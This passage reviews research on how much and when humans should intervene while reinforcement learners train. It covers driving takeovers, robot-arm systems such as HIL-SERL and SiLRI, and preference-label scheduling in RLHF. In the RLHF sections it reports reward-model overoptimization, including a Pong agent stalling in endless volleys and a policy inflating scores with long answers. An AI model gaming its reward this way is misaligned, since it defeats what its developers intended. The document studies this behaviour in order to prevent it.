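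A car can have few collisions because it barely moves. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL (2026)* reports fewer catastrophes in heavy simulated traffic for learners that received safety signals from a vision-language model. But these learners had no collisions and earned almost no reward in 28.6% of their test episodes, compared with 5.2% for the standard method, so some of the improvement may come from inactivity. Li and colleagues likewise found that HACO's policies drove cautiously and often gave way at intersections, probably because the human overseer tended to slow the car down during rescues. Collisions per kilometre would be a better measure than collisions per step, provided the policy also completes its routes.

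The timing of takeovers matters as well as their number. In *RoG-DAgger (2026)*, when a simulated expert took over 0.3 seconds later, the rate of collisions with the vehicle or person that had triggered the takeover rose from 11.1% to 28.0%. Taking over earlier than the default brought no clear improvement. Li and colleagues also tried asking the human to take over less often but for longer. The final success rate was 40%, about half the usual figure, but they ran this test only once and did not report collisions during training.

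### Calling for a reset

In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), the harm is getting stuck, for example when a robot pushes an object off a table and someone has to put it back. Their method, PAINT, trains the agent to avoid such states and to call for help when it has probably entered one. The call comes after the mistake, too late to prevent a catastrophe in the strict sense, but the human doesn't have to watch the agent.

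The agent learns a classifier that estimates the probability that it can still get back to where it started. When the estimate falls below 50%, the agent calls a person, who resets the scene and labels some of the states since the last reset. The agent can't get unstuck on its own, so the person only has to find the first stuck state. They can check the middle state, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat, which takes about 15 labels for 25,000 states. The agent then treats any action that leads to a stuck state as worse than every alternative that doesn't.

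PAINT needed 80 resets in a simulated task with a mug on a table and 124 in one with a peg that fits into a hole, or about one per 25,000 steps. This was up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods. In both tasks, requests became rarer as training progressed. In a maze, PAINT covered 200,000 states with 3,260 labels. With a running "cheetah" that could flip onto its back, it needed about 750 resets, roughly as many as a version that received a correct label at every step.

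PAINT can miss dangers that first appear late in training, because the classifier may label them safe and delay the next call. The agent in the maze also learned faster when it took random actions after classifying itself as stuck, since this produced more examples of stuck states. Taking random actions is harmless in a simulated maze but would be a bad rule for a car that had left the road.

### Whether accidents come early or in bursts

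Suppose an overseer prevents every accident while watching. If accidents happened at a constant rate, watching half the time would prevent half of them. If 80% happened in the first tenth of training, watching only that tenth would prevent 80%. The driving table can't show which case is closer to the truth, because the learning method and the human's share both change from row to row.

Other results suggest that accidents cluster. In Pong, attempted catastrophes fell from one in 166 observations to about one in 100,000 within 200,000 frames. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning (2026)* found brief bursts of violations when a learner met unfamiliar conditions, with the largest differences between methods early in training. These results favour close supervision at the start and again whenever conditions change. But an overseer who watched only the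 start would have missed the late failure in Road Runner. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also proved that no sparse schedule is safe in every environment.

One alternative is to move the early, accident-prone part of training into a simulator. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models (2026)*, a learner that practised directly in a racing task spent about 50,000 steps on the grass beside the track. Methods that trained inside a learned simulator took no unsafe steps in the real task during training. But Saunders and colleagues point out that simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people.

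Accidents can also repeat within a single attempt. *SafeManip (2026)*, a safety benchmark for robot arms, found that in one set of household tasks, a robot that broke a collision rule during an attempt broke it 3.1 to 4.5 times on average. Forty collisions could therefore come from about ten attempts, and one well-timed takeover might prevent several.

### What zero accidents can prove

If each trial independently has the same chance p of an accident, the chance of N trials without one is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. After N trials without an accident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the accident rate is therefore about 3/N.

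A record of 300 drives without an accident is compatible with an accident rate as high as 1%. At that rate, 10,000 more drives would produce about 100 accidents. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take three million drives without an accident, and few developers could collect that many except from vehicles already in public use.

N has to count only opportunities for the accident being measured. If a pedestrian stepped into the road in only 60 of 1,000 drives, and the car hit none of them, the limit for that situation is 5%, not 0.3%. Counting every step as a separate trial would also be misleading, because consecutive steps of one drive are not independent. If a human was ready to take over, the limit applies to the car and the human together, and a test of the car alone has to start again from N = 0.

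The rule also holds only if conditions stay the same, and they rarely do while a system is still learning. Even if Road Runner's first 16 million frames had contained no deaths, the formula would have given a limit of about one death in five million frames. The learner then found the top right corner, and its death rate climbed towards one in 200.

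## Robots trained in the real world with a human at the controls

A robot arm's mistakes on a workbench are rarely catastrophic, so researchers can let it fail and look for the amount of help that makes it learn fastest. Many of their recent systems build on HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025).

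### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

Training a new task goes as follows:

1. The operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A network trained on these examples then judges whether an attempt has succeeded, and its verdict is the only reward for completing the task.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations. These go into a *demonstration buffer*, a store of recorded steps.
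3. The robot practises while the operator watches. The operator can take over with a 3D mouse at any step, several times per attempt if necessary.
4. The robot's own steps go into a second buffer. The operator's takeover steps go into both.
5. A separate process keeps making off-policy updates to the critic and the policy, drawing half of every training batch from each buffer.
6. The operator steps in often at first and less often as the policy improves.

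The two buffers give human actions a large and lasting influence. Suppose the robot has taken 20,000 steps, 2,000 of them under human control, and the demonstrations add another 2,500 human steps. The human controlled 10% of the training steps, but human actions make up 55% of the average batch, because they fill all of the half drawn from the demonstration buffer and a tenth of the half drawn from the other buffer. A takeover step is about five times as likely to enter a batch as one of the robot's own steps. Taking over less often as training goes on saves the operator's time, but human actions still fill at least half of every batch.

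In Luo and colleagues' experience, the policy improves faster when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore. They warn against persistently giving long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the value estimates and can make training unstable, especially early on. However, they report starting with long, sparse takeovers themselves and moving to shorter ones as the policy improved. They give no rate for tapering interventions and no limit on the length or number of takeovers, so another laboratory would have to guess when long takeovers become persistent.

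### What HIL-SERL achieved

The tasks included inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and threading a belt over pulleys with two arms. On every individual task, the trained policy succeeded in all 100 test attempts without help. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours, except for the belt task, which took six. By the end of training, the intervention rate had fallen to zero on the tasks for which the researchers plotted it.

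Imitation learning did much worse, with an average success rate of 49.7%. On most tasks, the imitation learner used HG-DAgger and had as many attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar amount of human correction, so the gap comes mainly from how the two methods use human data. The HIL-SERL policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6. A policy that succeeds 100 times in a row could still have a failure rate of about 3%, and the researchers note that they did not vary the conditions extensively.

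To test whether the robot needed takeovers at all, they also trained it on three tasks without any and gave it 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30.

| Task | Success without takeovers | Success with full HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 48% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 100% | 100% |

The robot needed human takeovers to learn the dashboard task, and they helped with the memory card, but it could learn to flip the object without them. It learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower from 30 demonstrations and its own practice, as the researchers considered live corrections impractical for that task. These results compare some help with none, so they can't show how much help is best.

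### Leaving small mistakes alone

*SiLRI*, the method that *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* introduced in December 2025, comes with more explicit advice. Its developers say that stepping in at every minor mistake can slow training by making the policy rely on help. Their full procedure for operators has four steps:

1. Control the robot throughout the first three to five attempts, and complete the task each time.
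2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, leave it alone until the attempt runs out of time.
3. If it goes badly off course twice at the same place, take over earlier in the next attempt, where the deviation first begins.
4. If it fails five attempts in a row, control the whole of the next attempt and complete the task.

The second step uses robot time, but it saves human time and lets the learner experience its own mistakes. This step is acceptable because software keeps the gripper inside a box a few tens of centimetres wide.

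The operators observed that frequent correction slows training, but the researchers did not test this by varying how often operators intervened. They used the same procedure for every learning method to make the comparison fair. Even comparing training with and without the procedure would not isolate the effect of frequency, because the procedure also changes when takeovers begin and how long they last.

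SiLRI addresses a related problem, which is that operators are more reliable in some states than in others. It estimates the average human action in each state and the spread around it. The policy should then satisfy

‖π(s) − μ(s)‖ ≤ κ · σ(s),

where π(s) is the policy's action, μ(s) is the average human action, σ(s) is the spread and κ is a constant. Suppose κ is 2, and the operators' movements vary by 1 mm when they pick up an object but by 5 mm when they try to hang it on a hook. The policy should then stay within 2 mm of the average human movement at the pick-up, but it can differ by up to 10 mm at the hook. In training, the limit works as an adjustable penalty, so the policy mostly copies people where they are consistent and relies on reinforcement learning where they are not.

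The researchers trained robots on eight tasks, including opening a cabinet, folding a rag and inserting a USB plug. They report that SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On four of the tasks, they also ran 15 unaided tests per method under normal conditions and 15 more in which someone moved the object during the attempt. Each cell in the table gives the success rate under normal conditions, then with the object moved.

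| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93%, 7% | 93%, 33% | 100%, 93% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 53%, 27% | 27%, 20% | 67%, 47% |
| Hanging a decorative knot | 53%, 27% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 53% |
| Picking up a spoon | 87%, 27% | 47%, 27% | 87%, 80% |

HIL-SERL failed completely on the knot, although it had succeeded every time in its developers' own tests. The SiLRI paper points to the size of the space the robot had to explore. In its experiments, objects could move by up to 30 cm, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the gripper could rotate freely. The amount of human help that works in a small workspace may therefore be far too little in a larger one.

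### When corrections make the policy worse

In the same experiments, HG-DAgger did better than the reinforcement learners for the first ten minutes and needed about as much help or less. On the knot task, its success rate then fell to 40% as more poor corrections entered the training data. Even the operators made mistakes with the soft knot and small hook, and a policy that only imitates them learns those mistakes. SiLRI reached a stable 100% success rate on this task after 60 minutes.

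SiLRI showed a similar decline on the bin task when the researchers fixed the weight on imitation at 0.5 instead of letting it adjust. The robot learned to close the bin on its own within ten minutes, but got worse as it received more poor corrections. This fits the condition Ma and colleagues proved for GuidedSAC, that help must be at least as good as what the learner can already do. A tapering schedule would limit the damage, as would a learner that stops copying bad corrections.

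The operator's skill also mattered. On the block-pushing task, a skilled operator took an average of 99 steps to finish an attempt, and an unskilled one took 125. Across the two operators' training runs, SiLRI levelled off at a success rate of about 74%. HG-DAgger averaged 63% after an hour, but its confidence interval extended down to 40%. With one run per operator, these results give only a rough indication of how much skill matters.

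### Less human control and higher success

Several papers from 2026 report systems that succeed more often than HIL-SERL with less human control. The table shows averages over five tasks in each paper's own experiments.

| System | Success: new system | Success: HIL-SERL | Human share of steps: new system | Human share of steps: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | 82.5% | 58.0% | 32.3% | 47.1% |
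| UniIntervene | 88% | 81% | 14.6% | 34.3% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 83.7% | 0.8% | 54.0% |

PACT, Liu and colleagues' method for correcting inflated values before a takeover, leaves the human's role unchanged. It shortened average training time from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. Multiplying each task's training time by its intervention rate gives about 24 minutes of human control per task with PACT and 40 with HIL-SERL.

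*UniIntervene* instead has a program take over part of the operator's job. The program estimates how close the robot is to success, from 0 to 1, and checks whether this value is rising as fast as it should. It adds up the recent shortfalls, giving less weight to older ones, and multiplies the total by the distance still to go to get a score. If the value should rise by 0.02 per step but has not moved for five steps, the total shortfall is 0.1, ignoring the weights. The score is then 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 if the value is stuck at 0.3, but only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 at 0.9. When the score is high enough, the program looks up a similar failure in its records, finds a promising state that followed it, and steers the robot towards a state like that one.

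The paper's main results are 57% fewer human interventions and an 8.6% higher success rate. Both are relative changes, and in absolute terms the success rate rose by 7 percentage points. With 20 test attempts on each of five tasks, the margin of error on that increase is about 10 points, so the evidence for fewer interventions is much stronger than for higher success.

### Testing the robot without help

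Before training on the task begins, UniIntervene learns its rules for when to intervene, so the rules can become outdated as the policy improves. *UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, learns them during training. Its scheduler chooses between the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the robot back to a successful demonstration, and a program that carries out a plan for the task. Choosing the controller or the program incurs a small penalty, which discourages the scheduler from using them when they don't help.

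A scheduler like this could keep choosing assistance because it works reliably, without ever testing whether the policy still needs it. UniIntervene++ therefore regularly reserves periods in which the policy has to act alone. These periods get longer if the robot makes enough progress along the demonstrated path in several consecutive tests, and shorter if it strays too far or triggers a safety stop.

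In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its unaided success rate rose from zero to 88%. When the researchers replaced the learned choices with fixed probabilities, success fell from 88% to 75% on this task and from 85% to 80% on folding a towel. Both versions kept the unaided tests, so this is modest evidence that help should adapt to the learner.

Human control fell from 54% of training steps under HIL-SERL to 0.8%. The robot still had some form of help on 56% of steps, about as much as before, but nearly all of it came from programs.

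### Switching the help off

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSERL, which generates all of its corrections from one recorded demonstration. When the gripper is more than 2 cm from the relevant part of the recorded path, a program moves it to the nearest point, unless that would mean going backwards. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the program returns it to a safe position and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than 10 of these interventions, the program stops intervening for the rest of training.

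AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 unaided attempts on each of its six tasks. HIL-SERL did too, but it took 48 to 70 minutes on the three tasks that involved hanging something up, compared with 25 to 35 for AutoSERL. The two systems took about the same time on the other three. AutoSERL removed the need for human takeovers, but a person still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

Among these systems, AutoSERL comes closest to a direct test of how often to intervene on a real robot. On the plug task, the researchers varied the distance that triggers help. A distance of 0.5 cm caused very frequent interventions and left little room to explore, while 4 cm gave too little help. Both did worse than 2 cm. On a drawer-opening task, they varied when the help stopped:

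- When it never stopped, success peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined.
- When it stopped after a success with fewer than 50 interventions, the robot lost it too early.
- The limit of 10 worked best.

These results support the SiLRI operators' view that constant correction can hold a learner back, but they also show that too little help can cause problems. Each test covered only one task, though, and a shorter trigger distance changes where the robot gets help as well as how often. The helper also pulls the robot towards one fixed path, which a human operator wouldn't necessarily do.

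AutoSERL did less well in the UniIntervene++ experiments, where its success rate averaged 73.7% and a human controlled 14.3% of steps. In the ring task, for example, the gripper sometimes closed without catching the ring. AutoSERL guided the arm back to the recorded path but did not reopen the gripper, so the robot continued without the ring.

### What happens during and after a takeover

The content of a takeover can matter as much as the number of takeovers. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) set two rules for operators in *RaC*, a method for teaching robots long tasks by imitation:

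- *Recover, then correct.* The operator first brings the robot back to a familiar state, even if this undoes some progress, and then completes the current part of the task.
- *End the attempt after the takeover.* The robot does not go on to the next part.

The robot learns to retry from the first rule. If each try at inserting a hanger into a collar succeeds half the time, and the robot can always return to a good starting position, it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding within three tries. Robots rarely learn this from ordinary demonstrations. In a sample from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, only 3.7% of the attempts included a recovery.

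The second rule, ending the attempt after a takeover, affects which states the training data covers. If the robot carried on, it would start the next part of the task from a position that the human helped to create. The policy might never reach that position alone, so corrections from there may be of little use to it. Ending the attempt also saves the human's time for the earlier parts, which the robot has to master first. In a simulated assembly task, success improved faster with this rule than when the robot carried on after each takeover.

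A robot trained with RaC on five hours of data hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 attempts. An earlier system reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations, though it used a different robot and set-up. On the researchers' own robot, RaC also did better than HG-DAgger with the same amount of human data.

The second rule also distorts the intervention rate. Suppose a robot acts alone for 300 steps and an operator then controls it for 100. If the attempt ends there, the rate is 25%. If the robot carries on alone for another 400 steps, the rate is 12.5%, although the operator did the same work.

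To test I3L, their system for correcting robots over four rounds, Ai and colleagues gave the same starting policies either 100 more full demonstrations or 100 attempts with corrections. Average success without help was 58.3% after the extra demonstrations and 93.9% after the corrections. In a simulated fridge task, extra demonstrations lowered success from 39.6% to 30.4%, while corrections raised it to 90.0%. The human, or a scripted planner in the two simulated tasks, controls every step of a demonstration but only part of a corrected attempt, so less control gave better results when it was concentrated where the policy was failing.

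In the mug-hanging study, the share of time under human control fell during training for all three operators, who had different amounts of experience. This suggests that the decline doesn't depend on one person's habits. The study doesn't show which operator's habits were best for the robot, because they chose their own rates of intervention and also differed in skill.

### Why a lower intervention rate does not show that less help is better

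In most of these comparisons, nobody set the intervention rate, so it depended on how well the robot was doing. An operator who steps in when a robot is about to fail will step in less often for a robot that fails less.

Suppose an operator controls 60% of steps at the start of training, and this share falls linearly to zero as the robot learns. If this takes 60 minutes with one learning algorithm and 30 with a better one, the average intervention rates over an hour of training are 30% and 15%. The better algorithm halved the rate even though the operator followed the same rule for when to step in. Telling the operator to step in half as often with the first algorithm would also produce a rate of 15%, but the robot might learn more slowly.

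The published results fit this explanation. PACT keeps HIL-SERL's training set-up and changes only how the robot learns from the data, so its lower intervention rate is a result of better learning. Its developers also tested versions with one component missing, on a task in which the robot inserts a block into a board. After 30 minutes, these were the results:

| Version | Success | Intervention rate |
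|---|---|---|
| Full PACT | 90% | 32.5% |
| Without direct copying of corrections | 80% | 45.0% |
| Without the correction of inflated values | 60% | 41.3% |

In the UniIntervene experiments, adding a failure predictor to HIL-SERL reduced human control from 34.3% to 24.6%, but average success also fell, from 81% to 77%. Of the three versions compared, the one that got the most human help ranked second in success, so the intervention rate doesn't predict how they rank.

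The rate also depends on the operator and the set-up. HIL-SERL learned to wipe a whiteboard with 85% success in both the UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ experiments, which used the same model of robot arm. But the human controlled 30.5% of steps in the first and 63.1% in the second.

Comparisons between tasks can mislead in the same way. In the PACT experiments, HIL-SERL's operator controlled 43.6% of steps on the easiest task, pressing a toaster handle, and the success rate was 85%. On the hardest task, assembly, the operator controlled 56.0% of steps and the success rate was 10%. Harder tasks need more help and produce more failures, so more intervention would coincide with less success even if help was always useful.

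Too much help may still slow learning. AutoSERL's experiments with trigger distances and Harnack and colleagues' experiments with simulated arms are better evidence for this than falling intervention rates, because the researchers set how readily the robot got help and then measured what it learned.

### A randomised comparison

To find out whether fewer human takeovers improve learning, researchers would have to assign the frequency at random. They could use a task in which failures are harmless, and keep the robot, the learning algorithm, the demonstrations and the training time the same in every run. The experiment could work as follows:

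1. The operator presses a button whenever they would normally take over. The software grants all of these requests in some training runs, and a random half or quarter of them in others. The emergency stop always works.
2. Every takeover lasts the same time, say two seconds, so that only the number of takeovers differs between groups.
3. Each operator trains robots under every condition, in random order, so that differences in skill don't favour one condition.
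4. Someone who doesn't know which condition a policy came from tests it without help, from the same set of starting positions.

The analysis should compare runs by the share of requests the software was set to grant, even if the actual intervention rates differ. A run that goes well by chance will need few takeovers, so sorting runs by how much help each robot received would make a low intervention rate look better than it is.

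This design would show the effect of fewer takeovers, but runs with fewer takeovers would also contain less human data. A second set of runs could hold the total number of human steps constant and divide them into many short takeovers or a few long ones. A third set could compare help that decreases over training with help that stays constant, again with the same total. Operators may also start pressing the button earlier once they notice that the software rejects some requests, so the researchers should record every request as well as every takeover.

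The number of runs an experiment needs depends on how much results vary by chance. If final success rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between runs, an experiment needs about 35 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 20-point difference takes about nine runs per group. At 90 minutes per run, two groups of nine would take 27 hours of robot time. Three operators could share the work, each training three robots under each condition.

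## Preference labels for language models, how many and how often

When people train a robot, how much they help usually depends on how well the robot is doing. Developers of language models can fix the amount of help in advance, because they buy much of it as preference labels. They have to decide how many to buy and when during training to collect them.

### How choices become a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Liu, Shi and Sun describe the usual method, called RLHF for short. It has three stages:

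1. A language model learns to copy good answers that people have written.
2. People compare pairs of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the model that came out of the first stage.

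The second stage usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry* formula, which turns the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person chooses A is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

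Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, so the labels determine only the differences between scores. If both answers to a medical question are dangerous, the label shows which one is less bad, but not that both are unacceptable.

A preference label, unlike a takeover, leaves both answers as the model wrote them, so adding labels doesn't cut exploration short, and the rescue problem doesn't arise. But a label can't prevent harm at the time, because the person judges an answer the model has already written.

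### Offline, batched and online collection

Suppose a developer can afford 20,000 labels. In *offline* collection, the original model writes all 20,000 pairs of responses before any reinforcement learning. In *batched* collection, the original model might write the first 4,000 pairs, the retrained model the next 4,000, and so on for five batches. In *online* collection, the model changes after every small group of labels, or about 313 times if each group has 64.

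People do the same amount of labelling under the offline, batched and online schedules, but they judge different answers. Offline labels cover only answers the model wrote before training, while batched and online labels also cover answers it learns to write during training. DAgger similarly collects labels for the states the learner reaches as it trains.

### When the labels stopped early

The first large tests of this kind of training used simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which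 used 5,500 labels each. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 labels, in less than an hour of human time.

Their schedule put many labels at the start but never stopped asking. For Atari, people first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained agent. After that, the labelling rate was roughly proportional to

5 million / (T + 5 million),

where T is the number of frames played so far. The rate halves by frame 5 million and falls to a tenth of its starting level by frame 45 million. The researchers wanted a good reward model from the beginning, but they also needed labels for the new situations a better agent gets into.

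To test the second reason, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, using synthetic labels computed from the game's true score. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. With only three training runs per game, small differences in score mean little, but these long volleys are a different kind of failure from a slightly lower score. They concluded that human feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns.

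### When a policy outruns its reward model

The Pong agent is an example of *reward-model overoptimization*, in which a policy gets higher and higher scores from the reward model while the quality people care about stops improving or declines. It happens when the policy moves away from the outputs people judged. Suppose people compare answers of 50 to 200 words and usually prefer the longer one. The reward model may learn to give one point per 100 words. The policy can then get 10 points for a rambling 1,000-word answer, and there are no labels to correct that score because nobody has judged an answer that long.

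New labels on the policy's latest answers should correct the mistake. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, a simulated judge chose between them, and a new reward model learned from the choices. The policy then trained against that reward model. The judge had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models had 70 million in the main tests.

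In the first round, the judge's score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. When the researchers restarted the policy from its original version each round, the score no longer collapsed in later rounds. The gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's also narrowed but never closed, and most methods gained little after the third round.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. Reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 labels, or on a mixed sample of about that size, also avoided the collapse but did less well. They had no more labels than the first reward model, so at least some of the improvement must come from the labels being fresh. Pooling may have helped further because it provided more labels, 4,000 by the fourth round. The Atari reward models in 2017 trained on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would have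 enough influence, but discarding old labels seems to have been a disadvantage here.

New labels repaired the reward model more easily than they repaired the policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, a policy that had overoptimized early did not recover, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending the latest policy with its starting point worked better but did not fix the worst cases. A developer who doesn't want to restart therefore needs new labels before the policy has overoptimized too far. The experiments used small models and a simulated judge, so the number of useful rounds may differ for a large system.

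### Checking a tenfold saving

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, ran a much larger comparison at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 labels, using four methods:

- *Offline*: the original model writes every pair.
- *Periodic*: the researchers retrain both models from scratch after every 25,600 labels.
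- *Online*: both models change slightly after every 64 labels.
- *Online with guided choice*: the language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the system requests a label for the pair it expects to learn most from.

For the guided choice, 100 small networks each predict the chance that one answer beats the other, and the system selects the pair on which their predictions vary most. If half of the networks predict 90% and half predict 10%, the label will be evidence against half of them. If they all predict 50%, the label is essentially random and teaches them little. For a prompt about whether a comment on drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

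With guided choice, the model needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. The measure was how often the simulated judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts. This tenfold saving was measured, but it compares the full method with offline training, so it doesn't show how much comes from collecting labels continuously. It also provides little evidence about collecting labels in batches, because at 20,000 labels the periodic method had not yet reached its first retraining and was still the same as the offline one.

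Frequent updates could also be harmful. Models trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. The signal for an answer is its predicted chance of beating the other answer, minus one half. A constant of 0.05 would raise a likely winner's signal from +0.20 to +0.25 and the likely loser's from −0.20 to −0.15. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model also avoided the decline, but gave worse results.

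The paper also projects a thousandfold saving in labels, with 1 million achieving what would otherwise take 1 billion. The offline data end at 200,000 labels, and the projection extends fitted curves to 5,000 times that number, so it is much weaker evidence than the tenfold figure.

A simulated judge also answers immediately. Collecting 20,000 labels in groups of 64 takes 313 rounds. If people gave the labels and each round took an hour to send out, collect and train on, the process would take 13 days without a break. With batches of 4,000, many people could work in parallel, and training would pause for labels only five times.

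Selecting pairs by disagreement doesn't always help. In the 2017 experiments, requesting labels where three reward models disagreed gave worse results on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. *AERO* (2026) also uses an ensemble's disagreement to decide which answers to send for labelling. It compares online methods with the same label budget and prompts. Without these controls, a method that uses more labels or has easier prompts could look more efficient than it is.

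### Human labels for the pairs an AI gets wrong

A language model can label pairs far more cheaply than people can, so developers can save human labels for the pairs it probably gets wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in five steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. If GPT-4o preferred A but the reward model gives A 1 point and B 3 points, GPT-4o's label is probably wrong.
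3. The software reverses the labels with the strongest conflicts. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.
5. The final reward model relabels the whole collection.

The researchers tested this on two public datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries of Reddit posts. With human labels for 6% of the conversations, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs reached 89.6%, up from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone. With human labels for 7% of the summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs produced about a sixteenth of the gain on conversations and a fifth on summaries.

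How the reward model used the human labels mattered as much as which pairs people labelled. In a test that started with a weaker AI's labels for the conversations, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the method neither gave human labels extra weight nor filtered out doubtful AI labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%.

Xu and colleagues also tested collecting human labels in several batches, which improved accuracy by up to 4.2% compared with collecting them all at once. Smaller batches brought no clear further gain, and they recommend about two batches. Batching helps here because a better reward model is better at finding the remaining mistakes. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the reason for batching was to label new outputs as the policy changed, but the answers in these datasets never change.

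The saving depends on how the researchers defined a correct human label. The original labels contained many errors, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the labels for conversations and 20% for summaries. They then used the corrected labels both as the human answers and as the standard for measuring accuracy. To show the effect of the correction, the table gives the share of comparisons in which a newly trained model beat one that had only learned to copy good answers. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the comparisons.

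| Labels used for training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, as people gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after correction | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Training on the original human labels, which are like those a real project would get, was barely better than training on GPT-4o's. If people are right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote of five people is right about 90% of the time. Buying five votes for each targeted pair would raise the human share from 6% to 30%. The experiment is good evidence that people should label the doubtful pairs, but it probably understates how many human labels the method needs in practice.

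### What theory adds about choosing comparisons

Theorists have tried to work out how few comparisons are enough. Most assume that people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Many also assume that an answer's score is a weighted sum of d known features, so only the weights have to be learned.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make both assumptions. Their basic algorithm asks for one comparison per round. It estimates the weights, adds random noise to the estimate, finds a policy that would be nearly the best if the noisy weights were correct, and compares an attempt by this policy with one by the previous policy. The noise is larger where the labels leave the weights uncertain, which makes the system explore. The total regret after T rounds grows at most in proportion to

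√(κ · d³ · T),

leaving out logarithms, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound on average regret. The constant κ depends on the largest possible gap between two scores.

Asking people for one label at a time is impractical, so their second algorithm uses *lazy updates*. It collects a batch of attempts before it updates, then picks the pairs that would reveal the most about the weights. People can label the whole batch in parallel. In the researchers' experiments, this algorithm performed about as well as the basic one with significantly fewer comparisons. Both algorithms assume a training procedure that can find a nearly optimal policy for any set of weights, which nobody can guarantee for a large language model.

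*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) bounds the average gap in reward between the trained policy and the best one. With actively chosen comparisons, the bound is of order d√(κ/T), where d is the number of features and T is the number of labels. The constant κ can be very large, because a label carries little information when one answer almost always wins. It is about 9.5 if scores differ by at most 2 points, and about 22,000 if they differ by up to 10. The language model LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so even with κ = 9.5, bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take about 16 billion labels. The bound shows how the gap shrinks as labels accumulate, but it is far too loose to determine how many labels to collect. The paper's algorithm is more useful for the timing of labels, because the computation per update stays constant instead of growing with the number of earlier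 labels, which makes frequent updates more practical.

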